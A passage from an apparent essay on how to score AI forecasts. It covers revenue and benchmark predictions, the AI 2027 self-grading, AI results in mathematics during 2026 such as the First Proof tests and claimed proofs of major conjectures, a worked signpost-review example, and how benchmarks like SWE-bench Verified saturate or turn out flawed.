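The revenue forecasts were too low partly because the starting figure was out of date. By December 2024 the companies' combined rate was nearer $6.4 billion. Many participants also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting figure, but it grew about 4.8 times.

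The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, mostly because of the 30% forecast. Participants had doubted that a model could meaningfully help a novice. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category in April.

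The most important result for choosing signposts is that participants who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still expect slow progress towards human-level AI if they think benchmarks measure it badly. If so, even a perfect record of predicting benchmark scores would not settle which group is right about 2030.

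AI Digest repeated the exercise for 2026 with the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, whose *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* collects people's predictions. Most of the questions will be settled at the end of December, but one forecast has already proved too low. Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, gave a median forecast of 169 for the highest score on Epoch's capabilities index by the end of 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 passed that score in November by a margin equal to about four months of progress at the recent rate.

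### A Millennium Prize question that could resolve as a miss

The largest standing effort of this kind is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute set up to collect forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports the median forecasts of 339 experts, who expect that by 2030 AI will assist in 18% of American working hours (about four times the 2025 level), use 7% of the country's electricity (about seven times), and provide daily companionship for 15% of its adults (about two and a half times). Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but they cover adoption, which the older benchmark contests did not.

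The panel also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the experts' median forecasts from August and September 2025 as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving 50% or more and a quarter giving 10% or less.

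Forecasters with high estimates often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who suggested in January 2025 that a solution might be a year or a year and a half away. Those with low estimates mostly ignored him or discounted company statements. One quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who in June 2025 thought AI was "very far away" from offering anything serious on these problems.

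In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, and in November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). An expert who gave a solution by 2027 a 90% chance will probably still score badly, because the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years' wait after that, and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the Navier–Stokes solution can't qualify before September 2028. Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of code for a proof checker, without a conventional paper, so for the Riemann hypothesis the two years may not even have begun.

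Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who helps run the panel, found the two-year rule when he read the prize conditions. He explains his forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030, the latter twice the panel's median, mostly because he took Hassabis seriously. If 2027 ends without a prize, Mayland's Brier score will be 0.0004 and the median expert's will be 0.01. The expert who said 90% will score 0.81, although her view of what AI could do was the most accurate of the three. Mayland deserves his good score on the question as written, but anyone who uses the scores to decide whose judgement of AI to trust should also score forecasts of the date of the first accepted proof.

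Other registered forecasts had different flaws. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. Its median was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. The Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was also near 2035 a week before the proof. Mowshowitz (2026) warns in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that many people leave old forecasts in place, so the date forecasters believed at the time was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still far from 2026.

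The panel also has questions that events can't settle. In one, participants predict what share of the experts will agree in 2030 that AI has certain cognitive limitations, so they have to forecast their colleagues' opinions. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, readers noticed that the institute had reported a question of this type as if it were a direct forecast, and the institute corrected its account.

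### AI 2027 and its authors' grades

A scenario is harder to score than a list of probabilities. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, tells a detailed story in which AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027, leading to superintelligence by the end of that year. Its authors considered it one plausible course of events and gave no probability for each step. So when they graded the part covering 2025, they compared the pace of real progress with the story's. A quantity that had risen half as far as in the story scored 0.5.

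AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and judges most of the predictions without numbers to be on track. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October rather than June, as predicted in the scenario. The scenario also had the top SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the way there.

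The overall score depends heavily on how these separate results are combined. The authors averaged first within categories such as compute and revenue, and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66% of the predicted pace. Treating the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors rejected those figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less important than what AI can do. That reason is sensible, but they gave it after seeing the results. An event the story placed 24 months after publication would take 37 months at 65% of the predicted pace and 29 months at 84%.

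Other scoring choices mattered as much. Progress on METR's time horizon was 104% of the pace predicted by the forecasters' underlying model, but 66% of the pace shown in the graph they had published with it, which contained an error. They also marked themselves down on how much AI speeds up AI research. After a METR experiment, they decided that their original estimate for early 2025 had been too high, and their new estimate for late 2025 was only about equal to it. In a comment on the grading, they accept that this may have been unfairly harsh on the scenario.

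The authors' preferred method gave the lower overall figure, so they didn't simply flatter themselves. But grading their own forecasts left them free to choose methods after the event. They were more generous when grading the story's descriptions. They rated a passage about AI systems working more like employees "fairly accurate", although they conceded that few people were using agents through Slack or Teams as it described. They also passed sentences that they admitted were already true when written. In the story, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors now put the lead at zero to two months.

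An outside grader has different incentives, but not always better ones. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), whose keeper is unnamed, records the "loudest" public predictions. By September it had marked four of the five settled ones as misses, including a forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The *AI 2027* team had passed a similar claim. Loud predictions tend to be overconfident, so the 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, grades its own predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018, but it doesn't give the probabilities that would show how bold they were.

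The best remedy is probably to register the grading method along with the forecast. An outsider did this halfway through the forecast period of a 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks three of the essay's major predictions as on track and one as wrong, and states what evidence would reverse each verdict. *AI 2027* could have specified its grading categories and weights in April 2025 with almost no extra work.

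Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland moved their forecasts for advanced AI later during 2025. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reported that they had moved them earlier again. Both forecast when an AI would be so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

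Most of their reasons were measurements, such as new METR results and a faster doubling time, but one was Kokotajlo's judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut the time horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one. That cut is 1.6 doublings, which at his estimated rate accounts for roughly six months of the total shift of about a year and a half. He may well be right, but nobody had registered beforehand how impressive a model would have to be to change the requirement.

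### Which way the errors run

| What people forecast | Too low | Close | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores and contests | MATH and MMLU in both early contests, QuALITY, olympiad gold, OSWorld, Cybench | Video recognition, RE-Bench, FrontierMath | Altered images, SWE-bench Verified |
| Money | Revenue of three companies | OpenAI's revenue in *AI 2027* | OpenAI's value |
| Use and effects | OpenAI's rating of help with biological and similar weapons | Slow uptake of personal assistants in *AI 2027* | Speed-up of AI research, public concern |

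The right-hand column is enough to reject the claim, often made by people who follow AI, that forecasters always underestimate it. A narrower idea is that they underestimate it only where a computer or an answer key can check the work, since developers can then train a model on many attempts and reward the correct ones. Most of the large underestimates fit this idea, as does the Riemann hypothesis.

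The pattern has exceptions. SWE-bench has automatic tests, and companies work hard to improve their scores on it, yet AI Digest's participants and *AI 2027* both forecast scores that were too high. Revenue is the more serious exception, because customers decide whether to pay without an answer key. Some of the growth came from programming, where the work is easy to check. But Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning at a rate of about $2.5 billion a year in February 2026, only about a twelfth of the three companies' combined rate two months earlier. Other firms' programming tools also run on these models, so programming's true share is higher, but it is unlikely to explain all the growth.

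Too few forecasts of real-world effects have been settled to show whether people tend to forecast too high or too low. The low forecast depends on a company's rating of its own models, and the high forecast on AI research depends on estimates that its authors later revised. A clearer test is due at the end of 2027. The expert panel's median forecast is that driverless cars will provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips that year, up from 0.27% in late 2024. Mayland expects regulation and city-by-city expansion to slow growth and forecasts 2.2%, which assumes that the share doubles every year.

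### Short-range scores and long-range claims

A forecaster who is excellent at predicting the next year might have no special insight into 2040. Participants in the tournament forecast both the 38 resolved questions and the chance of various catastrophes by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between their accuracy on the resolved questions and their forecasts of the long-run risks.

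This may be partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities, which a cautious person can forecast well whatever she thinks about the next century. The sample is also small, at 38 answers. But the AI Digest survey found a similar result with questions much closer to the subject. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

Having far more questions helps only to a limited extent. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms, covering periods from hours to years. Events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, though with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Nobody has a comparable record for forecasts decades ahead. The same problem applies to AI forecasters, which by late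 2026 matched or beat the best people at ordinary questions. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) calls for research on how that success declines on less traditional kinds of question.

Short-range scores are still useful for exposing bad reasoning. Suppose someone defends a forecast for 2040 by saying that AI can't do serious mathematics. Events in 2026 could disprove that claim, and if they do, she should become less confident in the forecast too. Her confidence should fall by less if the forecast rested mainly on how slowly companies reorganise their work.

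The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%. The result will favour the specialists by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if he doesn't, which would give people who expected AGI in 2035 little reason to change their minds.

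## Mathematics in 2026: a diary and a fixed test compared

In 2026 mathematicians used both methods to track what AI could do in their subject. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, started a public news diary, with unusually good notes, that lists AI contributions to one collection of open problems. Another group ran First Proof, a fixed test that gave AI systems unpublished research questions on set dates. The two records led to quite different beliefs about the same systems, and the difference widened during the year.

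### Tao's list of Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed hundreds of problems. Some turned out to be easy, while others have resisted experts for decades. In early 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website, mainly for his own use, according to Quanta Magazine. A problem could stay "open" on the site because nobody had noticed it was already solved. In autumn 2025 a mathematician named Sawhney typed one such problem into ChatGPT and got back a reference to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then found overlooked solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

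Scientific American later reported, citing Tao's list, that AI tools had helped get about 100 problems marked as solved since October. Most of that help was literature search. Mathematicians are glad to have it, but reading the figure as 100 new proofs would be badly wrong.

Tao's list guards against this mistake by separating literature searches from new proofs, and proofs with no known predecessor from those that turned out to have one. Problem 281 was first listed as an AI proof with no earlier solution, then moved to another part of the list when someone found an earlier solution. The list also carries a warning that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, so a count of solved problems is not very informative unless the reader knows which ones they were.

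Problem 728 shows how much an entry can change. In January Tao wrote that AI had solved it more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt, and that as far as he knew nobody had published a solution. In most earlier cases, he added, someone had later found a published solution. Tao reported in a follow-up that the mathematician Carl Pomerance had shown how methods from one of his own older papers also solve the problem. The AI proof was still the first to address the problem explicitly, partly because the original wording was faulty and allowed trivial answers.

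The list can't show failures that nobody reported. On 17 January, Tao (2026) called this one of the biggest biases in judging AI tools, in a post on the social network Mastodon. People who try a tool on an open problem and fail have little reason to say so, and if they do, few others share it. He commended Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, who were running leading models on open problems and recording every outcome. They found a success rate of one or two per cent on Erdős problems. With over 600 problems open, that is still about six to twelve solutions, but Tao noted that they were overwhelmingly at the easy end and that the median problem was not yet within reach.

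Their website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, also has labels for attempts that fall short of a solution. Reviewers can mark an attempt as incorrect, trivial, partial, or a copy of a known result. They can also mark it as a "technicality" if it fits the wording of the problem but misses its point.

A larger trial in May found a similar rate. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an AI agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars per problem. The agent wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. But the number of successes is disputed, which makes knowing the number of attempts less useful. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine were formal statements belonging to seven problems, and they count only four of those as unambiguously resolved.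 In the other cases, the agent had settled some parts of a problem, one possible reading of it, or a variant.

### First Proof

Erdős problems have been public for so long that it is often hard to tell whether an AI system has found a new proof or reproduced a known one. In February 2026 the First Proof team published ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had answered all ten, with proofs of at most five pages, but had never put the answers online. They posted encrypted answers, gave everyone a week to try the questions, and then released the answers unencrypted.

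In the organisers' own trial beforehand, the publicly available models ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think got two of the ten right. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that outsiders' attempts together solved at least six, but that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check and sometimes couldn't tell how much of the work the AI had done.

OpenAI's entry shows the difficulty. PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success* reports that experts thought at least five of an unreleased model's ten attempts were probably correct, and had changed their minds about one that earlier seemed right. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff sometimes suggested retrying promising strategies and, for some problems, picked the best of a few attempts. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* points out that the rules forbade such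 help. The score of five out of ten therefore reflects staff help, unlike the two out of ten that a member of the public could get.

For the second batch, the organisers ran every test themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They collected ten new questions with proofs of at most eight pages and tried them on several public models for up to 30 minutes each. No model solved any of them. Between 28 May and 1 June, the organisers then gave four systems 24 hours each, with no human input. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Academic teams built the other three, harnesses that called public models many times and checked the answers.

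Thirty specialists graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. Two or three referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or worth rejecting. The top two grades on this scale counted as a pass. The grading also had a good rule for unclear cases. A referee who was unsure whether a gap was minor had to ask whether she would trust a competent colleague to fix it without checking the result.

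At least one system passed on seven of the ten questions. Published counts differ for the best system, a harness called ProofCouncil. Nature reported six, and Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported six or seven. The organisers' announcement of the third batch implies seven, with five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Even after refereeing, a signpost with a threshold of seven would have needed a rule for which count to use.

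Each contributor had also preregistered a statement about how hard and novel their problem was. Richard Schwartz's question was a variant of a problem about paper Möbius bands that had been open for almost 50 years before he solved it. He wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own. Three systems solved his question, all by translating his published proof to the new setting, and several solutions borrowed his terminology without citing him.

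The statements also suggest that the human effort a problem takes is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Larry Guth's geometry question took him about two weeks, working on it a third of the time, and no system made substantial progress on it. A question about random processes took its authors four to five weeks, but one system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees.

The third batch followed in October, with proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil answered nine of ten questions correctly for a total of $1,888, and that GPT-6 Astra alone answered seven for $36. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists three other entrants, including one built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download. All of that system's submissions contained major errors. Referees found that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations.

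First Proof's success rates are imprecise because they are based on only ten questions. If those questions were a random sample, a score of seven would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. Both ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model gained two points between June and October, but on different questions, so part of the gain could be luck. The questions are also not quite typical of research, because each has a short proof that somebody has already found.

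### From unit distances to the Riemann hypothesis

While First Proof tested public models on short questions, companies were trying their systems on famous problems. Adamczewski and Bloom list the announcements up to August. On 20 May OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an Erdős problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 19 July Levent Alpöge, working with Claude Fable 5, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. OpenAI announced results on ten more problems on 1 August and its Navier–Stokes solution in September.

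On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the total number of problems posed, which most announcements omit. It was about 4,000, so OpenAI published something on 9% of them. About 63% of the 372 results were full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems posed. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, but for other problems and possibly with far more computing on each. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the new proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and his colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

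The typical result in the release used about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. The most striking result, which did not come from the standard procedure, concerned the Riemann hypothesis. This is the conjecture that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the strip's edges, but the new proof excluded them from a quarter of the strip's width.

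The same day, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) quotes a specialist who had worked on the conjecture for years and found the proof's central construction completely new. On 26 October OpenAI published two more proofs. One settled the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, which the company describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The other solved half of a Millennium Prize problem by showing that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of outside experts,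 including Douglas and Gross, accepted the Yang–Mills proof in November but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it rests on.

Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, and checking it against criteria already written took a day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his four machine checks, one of which used a second, independently written checker, finished without errors on 21 November. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the Lean community's own checks matched four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted about a week before: whether the formal statement expresses what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the checker.

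### What each reader would have believed

The table shows roughly what someone could reasonably have concluded from following only one kind of record. The diary column covers both the Erdős problems and the announcements.

| Date in 2026 | From the diary | From First Proof |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | AI solves one or two open Erdős problems in a hundred, mostly easy ones | No results yet |
| End of February | The same, and many "new" proofs turn out to be old | Public models answer about 2 short research questions in 10 |
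| 10 June | AI has disproved one famous conjecture | The best system answers 6 or 7 in 10, and one model alone about 5 |
| September | AI can solve a Millennium Prize problem | No change |
| 14 October | AI can solve hundreds of open problems, a few of them central | The best system answers 9 in 10, and one model alone 7 |
| 26 October | AI can settle major questions in analysis and mathematical physics | No change |
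| 21 November | With an expert guiding it, AI can prove the best-known conjecture in mathematics | No change, with the next test due in January |

For a mathematician who wants help with a lemma, the right-hand column is the better guide. First Proof gives her a rough idea of how often a public model will succeed and what it will cost. Its referees also found that AI solutions in June tended to treat routine steps meticulously and the hardest ones superficially, so she knows where to look for mistakes. In February it gave a sober figure when bolder claims mixed human and machine work. She would have learned little about any of this from the news that the Riemann hypothesis had a proof.

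But the right-hand column gave almost no warning of November's Riemann proof. First Proof accepts only public models, allows them a day, forbids human guidance and asks for proofs of a few pages. These rules make its rates meaningful, but the Riemann proof met almost none of them. Alpöge had worked with Claude for months, and the proof is far longer than a few pages. According to Torres's summary, Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine contrasts this long collaboration with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. First Proof also has little room left to measure improvement, since a system that answers nine out of ten questions can gain only one more.

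The diary showed progress before the fixed test did. OpenAI announced the unit distance result three weeks before the second batch came out, and the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis preceded the full proof by 45 days. A reader had to know enough mathematics to see that these entries mattered more than a hundred literature searches. Even then, they were easy to underrate, as the late dates on Metaculus suggest.

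Later results don't make January's success rate of one or two per cent wrong. Tao was describing the models of the time, and he said "not yet". Using a success rate as a forecast requires a further assumption about how fast the models will improve. If a reader assumed they would improve slowly, the error was in that assumption rather than in the measurement.

### One model, tested both ways

The gap between typical and best-case performance partly reflects different systems, budgets and amounts of human help. Adamczewski and Bloom's test removes many of these differences. Bloom had criticised using Erdős problems as a benchmark because many were obscure and had easy solutions. For this test he chose the most interesting and apparently difficult ones that were still open in August 2026. These yielded 68 conjectures. For each, a system had one attempt, $300 and 72 hours to find a proof or disproof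 in Lean without human help.

GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems, and the four other models resolved none. Based on that score alone, the model's success rate was 3% and each success cost about $10,000. In less systematic tests, Adamczewski and Bloom then gave the same model more attempts and larger budgets, and it resolved three more. One was Erdős's problem number 1, a conjecture from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. The model found that the conjecture is false.

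All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or $44,000 for each of the five conjectures. GPT-6 Astra resolved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, while 172 attempts on 56 others failed. As with METR's tasks, the average obscures large differences between problems. The model could reliably solve a few hard ones but could not solve most of them at any budget the testers tried. The test may also understate ability because it requires proofs in Lean, and a model can find a correct argument but fail to formalise it.

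The 3% figure is useful for deciding whether to pay for a single attempt, while the five are useful for judging whether any famous conjecture will remain unsolved for another decade. That second judgment should also account for companies being able to spend far more than $220,000.

### Solved problems as a proxy

On 11 September, twenty-five Fields medallists published a declaration objecting to the way AI companies use open problems. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) explains that the declaration grew out of a week of discussions and that the signatories thought the matter too urgent for wider consultation. *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) notes that it came a week after AI solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics.

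The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems. 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, details their argument that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. When people solve a famous problem, they have usually found a new idea, which others then explain and simplify until students can learn it. Companies that try to maximize the number of solved problems can raise that number while the ideas go unexplained, an example of Goodhart's law. The medallists also complain that hurried announcements leave out earlier work, and they worry about how students will learn to do research if AI answers the questions that used to train them.

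By 18 September over 7,000 people had signed. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, who thinks the objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before. Mathematicians already accept proofs that rely on computers, and a classification theorem whose proof is too long for any one person to fully absorb.

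The medallists' point applies to Tao's list and First Proof as much as to the companies' announcements, because all of them count proofs. Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledge that they have no concrete way to test whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions, which they consider at least as important as proving. The Riemann proof is therefore strong evidence about AI's ability to prove theorems but much weaker evidence about its ability to choose what to prove, and a forecaster who expects AI to take over mathematical research would be wrong to treat it as settling both.

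People can forecast whether mathematicians will come to understand a proof, though this takes longer to judge than whether the proof is correct. Two days after the Riemann announcement, Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof, written with three AI systems, still depended on thirteen hypotheses it did not itself prove. A forecaster could ask whether a leading journal will accept, by the end of 2027, a proof under 500 pages long that specialists can follow without relying on the Lean code. If someone who shares Nguyen's optimism gives this 60% and someone who shares the medallists' worry gives it 20%, an acceptance would favour the optimist by three to one.

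## Running both methods and deciding when to act

A team can keep a news diary and a list of signposts side by side as long as it never counts the same event twice. It can use diary entries to write signposts, but only events after a signpost is registered can test it. For example, if a proof of the Riemann hypothesis prompts someone to write a signpost about famous conjectures, that proof can't also count as evidence when the signpost comes due.

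### A year's work for four people

Suppose four people want to follow AI for a year from 1 September 2026. Two of them hold rival views and write the signposts together. A third keeps the diary, and the fourth, who wrote none of the signposts, judges them.

- *By 31 August*, the two authors agree on about ten signposts, give each a probability on both views, and publish the list with criteria that a stranger could apply.
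- *Every week*, the diary keeper adds entries under a fixed inclusion rule and tells the judge about any event that may settle a signpost.
- *On 1 December, 1 March and 1 June*, the judge rules on the signposts that have come due and the team updates its probabilities. It then goes through the diary and logs every important surprise that no signpost covered as a gap in the list. The authors can register new signposts at this point.
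- *On 1 September 2027*, the judge rules on the rest and scores the whole year, and the team looks for kinds of gap that kept recurring.

Fixed dates stop the team from meeting only when something exciting has happened. They also delay decisions, because the team would not assess an event on 2 December until three months later. The team should therefore agree beforehand on a few events that would trigger an extra meeting.

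### A completed quarterly entry

The entry below, for the review on 1 December 2026, uses real results, but the team and probabilities are invented. The fast view is that by the end of 2028, AI systems will carry out AI research at a leading laboratory without people directing them, and the slow view is that they won't.

| Signpost for 30 November, registered 31 August | Fast view | Slow view | Result | Likelihood ratio |
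|---|---|---|---|---|
| One public model, without an added harness, passes at least 8 of the 10 questions in First Proof's third batch | 50% | 20% | Missed, with 7 | 0.63 |
| The record on Epoch's capabilities index reaches 172 | 35% | 10% | Met, with 174 | 3.5 |
| A model completes at least 35% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index (developers' own results count) | 60% if the index signpost is met | 40% if the index signpost is met | Met, with 41.3% | 1.5 |

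- *Calculation*: The team began the quarter at 40% on the fast view. The three ratios multiply to 3.28, which raises it to 69%.
- *Judge's note*: Both of the signposts that came true did so through one model, Claude Fable 5.2.
- *Gaps*: No signpost covered famous open problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis. Nor did any cover the pace of progress inside a company, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated.
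- *Contrary evidence*: In Epoch's trial on its own work, no model met the standard for employees on any task.
- *New signpost*: If Epoch repeats that trial by 31 August 2027, a model will meet the standard on at least one task (fast view 80%, slow view 45%). Only results from after today count.
- *Successor*: The authors wrote the next index signpost, a score of 180 by 31 May 2027, on 31 August.
- *Overall judgement*: 75%, mainly because of METR's estimate.
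- *Action*: The fast view has passed 60%, the level the team had set for a review of its own plans, so it will spend half a day on one next week.

The third signpost had two sets of probabilities, one for each result of the second, because the two signposts were not independent. Its estimated overall chance was 40% on the fast view and 15% on the slow one. If the team had used those overall figures, it would have moved to 80% instead of 69%.

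METR's estimate was arguably the most relevant evidence of the quarter, but the calculation didn't include it, which is why the entry has a second number. The strict figure shows what the team learned from evidence it chose in advance. The overall judgement also takes account of everything else, which leaves more room for bias. After a few years the team can check which of the two was more accurate.

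### Changing the list without moving the goalposts

Some signposts will need repair during the year because a company withdraws a model, a data source changes, or the wording turns out to be ambiguous. The people who wrote the signposts should be free to repair them, but they will feel the need most strongly when a signpost is about to count against their views.

Besides keeping a version history, the team should score retired signposts on their original wording. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance each and only five happen. Her average Brier score is 0.29, worse than if she had answered 50% every time. If she quietly retires three of the five misses before they come due, her score improves to 0.20, although she knows no more than before. If a fault makes a signpost impossible to judge, the team should mark it "void" and publish the number of voids next to the score.

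The team should also write a successor signpost before the old one's result arrives, since afterwards they would know which threshold suited them. A threshold set this early can turn out to be too easy. In August, a score of 180 by the end of May looked demanding, but after a score of 174 in November, ordinary progress would be enough to reach it. The team can add a harder signpost in December, but the easy one stays on the list.

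### When a benchmark wears out

Benchmarks also stop being useful for reasons unrelated to the forecaster. One is *saturation*, when scores on a test are so high that it no longer separates systems. Sarma and colleagues recount that GPT-3 scored about 43% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since then, many leading models have scored in the high 80s, only a few points apart.

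A benchmark can saturate well below 100%. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 repairs to real software, and a system passes each one if its code satisfies automatic tests that it can't see. OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024 after software engineers checked 1,699 candidate problems, with three engineers reviewing each one. For a year and a half, developers reported scores on it with nearly every major release. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop using the benchmark.

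The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were the cause. It audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole set. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as the exact name of a new function, so they rejected correct code. If correct code can't pass the flawed problems, the highest score a system can fairly earn is about 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

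A system could beat that limit by remembering the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning mentioned a setting that the tests required but the task did not. The model apparently knew about the setting from the software's release notes. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce the original repair or the exact text of some problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

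The forecast for this benchmark in AI Digest's survey was too high partly because the test was broken in a way that nobody had yet measured.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but it became unreliable faster than its predecessor had. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A second audit then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, some because their tests were so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. Since only about 70% of the tasks were sound, at least ten points of the 80.3% must have come from broken ones. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

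A team could have protected itself by checking 20 random tasks from a successor before adopting it. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the chance that all 20 are sound is 0.7²⁰, less than one in a thousand. The flaws are hard to spot, and OpenAI had five engineers look at each suspect task. But even a reader who recognised only half of the broken tasks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

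The team should also decide in advance when to retire a benchmark. For instance, it could do so when the best score passes 90% of the score for solving every sound task, or when the top three systems' scores have been within the margin of error at two reviews in a row. On 500 tasks, that margin is about 3.5 points either way for a score of 80%. An audit that finds more than a tenth of the tasks faulty should be sufficient reason to retire the benchmark. The team should then run the old and new benchmarks together for at least one quarter, so that it can tell whether a change in scores comes from the models or from the new test.

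### How often an alarm is right

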